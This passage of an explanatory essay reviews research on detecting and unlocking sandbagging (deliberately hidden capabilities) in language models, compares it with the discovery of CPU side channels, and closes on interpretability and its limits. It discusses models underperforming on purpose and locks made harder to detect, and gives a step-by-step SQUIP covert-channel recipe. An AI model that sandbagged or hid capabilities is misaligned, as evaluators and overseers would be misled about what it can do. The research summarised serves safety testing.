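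They also explained why gentler attempts had failed. In one model, the locked state sat at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at +68. As they moved the position up from −28, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61% of the way across, where it jumped. Setting the position to 0, a common way of switching something off inside a network, recovered only 26% of the hidden performance because 0 is on the locked side of the jump.

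A direction found with grade-school science questions also released hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, so a tester doesn't always need examples of the dangerous skill. But the direction for a lock made by fine-tuning didn't work on a lock made by a prompt. The method also needs at least two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged responses from the same model. The researchers could get these because they had the password or knew when the model would answer honestly.

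The method failed on *circuit breaking*, a kind of training that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), researchers installed four kinds of lock on a skill, including circuit breaking, in three small models. They also recovered the skill without changing the weights, where their theory of the locks predicted this would work.

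The latest results come from Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (November 2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They used a method from brain research to group attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a text. They gave each model 400 questions, measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads varied together, and grouped the heads that tended to vary together.

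When the models were prompted to underperform, the links within these groups weakened in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming groups. The drops were small, from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, but rewording the honest prompt never shifted the figure by more than 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the hidden skill than switching off random heads, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models answered honestly.

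On two locked Mistral models, however, fine-tuning recovered little of the skill, while prompting and a method guided by these groups recovered most of it. This reverses the ranking that Greenblatt and Taylor and their colleagues found, so a tester can't rely on fine-tuning for every lock. The value of *d* for any one method seems to depend on how the lock was made, which a tester who suspects a hidden skill usually won't know.

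All these locks also differ from Spectre because people built them on purpose. Taylor and colleagues think a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. They also point out that direct training can make a lock harder to detect, because the model doesn't need to write out a plan to underperform. Nobody built Meltdown on purpose, and nothing in the chips worked to hide it, but it stayed unknown until someone thought of running the test.

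### Studying processors like nature

Engineers may not be able to work out from a processor's design what the chip will reveal. In their talk *SQUIP and Why We Need To Study Processors Like Nature*, Gast and Gruss (2023) argue that computer systems have outgrown anyone's ability to understand them completely or prove them secure. They recommend the method of the natural sciences: asking a question, forming a hypothesis, deriving a prediction, testing it, analysing the result and comparing it with others.

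Their example is a leak they found in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips. These chips keep instructions that are waiting to execute in several separate queues, and multiplications go into only one of them. Gast and Gruss hypothesised that if this queue filled up, the next instruction that needed it would hold up everything behind it, even with room left in the other queues. They filled the queue with slow multiplications, timed the processor, and used the resulting delay as a covert channel:

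1. The receiver runs just enough multiplications to fill the queue, 16 on Zen 2 or 18 on Zen 3, and times them.
2. The sender runs on the same core's other thread. To send a 1 it runs multiplications of its own, and to send a 0 it runs instructions that do nothing.
3. The receiver reads a delay as a 1.

On Zen 2 the channel carried about 2.2 megabits a second with 0.71% errors, and between virtual machines it carried about 0.87 megabits a second. The researchers also used it to recover an RSA key from the square-and-multiply procedure. Before measuring Apple's M1, they predicted where the delay would appear by adding up the places available to waiting multiplications (28 + 28 + 12 = 68). They then timed runs of roughly 40 to 80 multiplications to check the prediction.

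The method can still produce a wrong explanation that lasts for years. After the 2016 prefetch attack, researchers measured the effect correctly but misunderstood its cause. Gruss wrote in 2020 that, as a result, published work had described some practical attacks as impossible.

Researchers who study how language models work internally have been moving in a similar direction. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that a complete account had proven difficult, and that the team now prefers work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic uses such tools in monitors on its live systems, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.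 Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire has not given up on the larger aim. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports that people could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image model, and that ordinary improvements to its design raised that to 99–100%. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron roles he examined have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters objects that nobody outside the leading companies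 can tell whether it holds for their unpublished designs.

Explanations of this kind need careful controls. In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions using the standard statistics of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends that researchers test each explanation against specific alternatives. The experiments on locked models did some of this. Le and colleagues repeated their edits along random directions, and Niyigaba and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of heads for each comparison.

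Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, knowing the parts may not be enough. Chip designers knew what caches and branch predictors did, and Intel's manuals stated that speculation fills the cache. Gruss describes the general problem as components that each work correctly but become insecure when combined. Cammarata also wants to study how neurons work together, so his approach might catch some combinations, but there would be many to check. By Kocher's argument about pairs, a processor with 20 notable features has 190 pairs, and a single layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million.
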